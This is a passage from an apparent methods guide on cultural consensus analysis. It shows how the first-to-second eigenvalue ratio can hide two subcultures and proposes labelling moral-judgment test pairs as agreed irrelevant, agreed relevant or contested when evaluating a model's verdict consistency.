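To check whether a group shares one set of answers, researchers tabulate 2M − 1 for every pair of people and run a factor analysis on the table. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern of agreement it accounts for, and each person has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely their answers follow it. By the usual rule of thumb, the group has a single culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and everyone's loading on the first factor is positive.

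This check worked as intended on beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When women said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When they said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 women had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that the women had no coherent shared beliefs about remedies.

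But the check can fail when a panel contains two cultures that agree on most questions. Suppose a panel has n people from each of two countries, all with the same competence D. The countries' answers are opposite on a share q of the questions and identical on the rest.

1. Two people from the same country have a corrected agreement (2M − 1) of D².
2. Two people from different countries have a corrected agreement of D² on the shared items and −D² on the opposite ones. The average is (1 − q)D² − qD², or (1 − 2q)D².
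3. One factor represents what everyone shares, and all its loadings are equal and positive. Its eigenvalue is nD² + n(1 − 2q)D², or 2nD²(1 − q).
4. The other represents the split, with positive loadings for one country and negative loadings for the other. Its eigenvalue is nD² − n(1 − 2q)D², or 2nD²q.

The ratio of the shared factor to the split is therefore (1 − q)/q. If the countries give opposite answers to 25% of the items, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3, and every loading on the first factor is positive. The panel then passes as a single culture, if we ignore chance variation in the answers. In the earlier example, Panels A and B disagreed about 40 of the 200 borrowing stories, so q is 0.2. If the two panels were the same size, merging them would give a ratio of 4.

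A minority is even easier to miss. If a fifth of the panel comes from the second country and gives opposite answers to 40% of the items, the ratio is about 4.3 and all the loadings are still positive. The minority's estimated competence would also be only about a quarter of the majority's, so people with a different view would look like people who don't know their own culture.

If q is above a half, the split becomes the larger factor. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) reports a case like this in the United States Senate. On 19 votes of interest to trade unions, the first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, but more than half of the senators had negative loadings. A researcher who looked only at the ratio would have wrongly concluded that Democrats and Republicans strongly agreed.

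Mueller and Veinott use a method that looks for several groups, each with its own answers. It sorted the senators almost perfectly by party without using party labels. On the Guatemalan remedies, it found two groups of women who agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about 14. On those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other tended to do the reverse. With about two dozen women, the exact number of groups is uncertain, but such a clear pattern would be unlikely if the women lacked coherent beliefs.

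Groups within a single town or profession can also hold different sets of beliefs. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) found two sets of beliefs about bleeding after childbirth in rural Bangladesh, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones. In *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, Anders, Alario and Batchelder provide software for finding such groups. In *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) instead test how much better the shared answers predict individual responses than guessing does.

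The simplest safeguard for a validation panel is to check each country's percentages for each pair before running any of these analyses. If two equal halves of the panel give opposite answers on some pairs, the merged panel will split about evenly on those pairs, whatever the overall ratio.

### Labelling the pairs

The tester can then give each pair one of three labels, using cutoffs chosen before seeing the answers. With 100 people per country, reasonable cutoffs would be:

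- **Agreed irrelevant:** in every country, at least 80 people say that the feature should make no difference.
- **Agreed relevant:** in every country, at least 80 people say that it should make a difference, and in the same direction.
- **Contested:** all other pairs.

If 80 people on a panel of 100 agree, more than 70% of the country probably does too. A panel of 30 would need 26 people to agree for similar confidence. It also becomes harder for every country to meet the cutoff as more are added. If 85% of people in each of ten countries consider a feature irrelevant, each panel of 100 has about a 93% chance of reaching 80, but all ten will reach it only about half the time. Before calling a pair contested, the tester should collect more answers in any country that narrowly missed the cutoff. Limits that protect basic rights still apply whether or not a pair is labeled contested.

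The table shows the labels applied to the borrowing stories. It also includes 50 invented pairs in which the man breaks the item either by accident or on purpose. Both panels consider that difference relevant to whether he must pay.

| Label | Pairs | What to count | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed irrelevant | 160 | Changed verdicts, as faults | 18 (11.25%) |
| Contested | 40 | Changed verdicts, reported separately | 12 (30%), of which 4 are defensible |
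| Agreed relevant | 50 | Changes in the expected direction | 42 (84%) |

The tester should report the three results separately, because a single total would hide what the model does well or badly. A model that always gave the verdict that the man must pay would score perfectly on the first row and zero on the last. An ordinary invariance test has only the first kind of pair, so no model could score higher on it than this one. The eight unchanged verdicts in the last row may not all be failures, since a panel can think intention should count but still want the man to pay either way. The tester can find out by asking the panel for its verdict on both versions.

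Each result also needs a margin of error. For 18 changes in 160 pairs, the margin is about five percentage points. The second model from the earlier example, with 24 changes (15%), may therefore be no less consistent than the first.

Finally, the tester should publish each person's answers with their country, age and schooling, after removing anything that could identify them. Other researchers could then apply a different cutoff or look for groups the tester hadn't thought of. Mueller and Veinott could find the two groups of Guatemalan women only because the women's individual answers were still available after more than twenty years. Breaking down the Moral Machine's slider answers by country would also be an easy first look at where people disagree.
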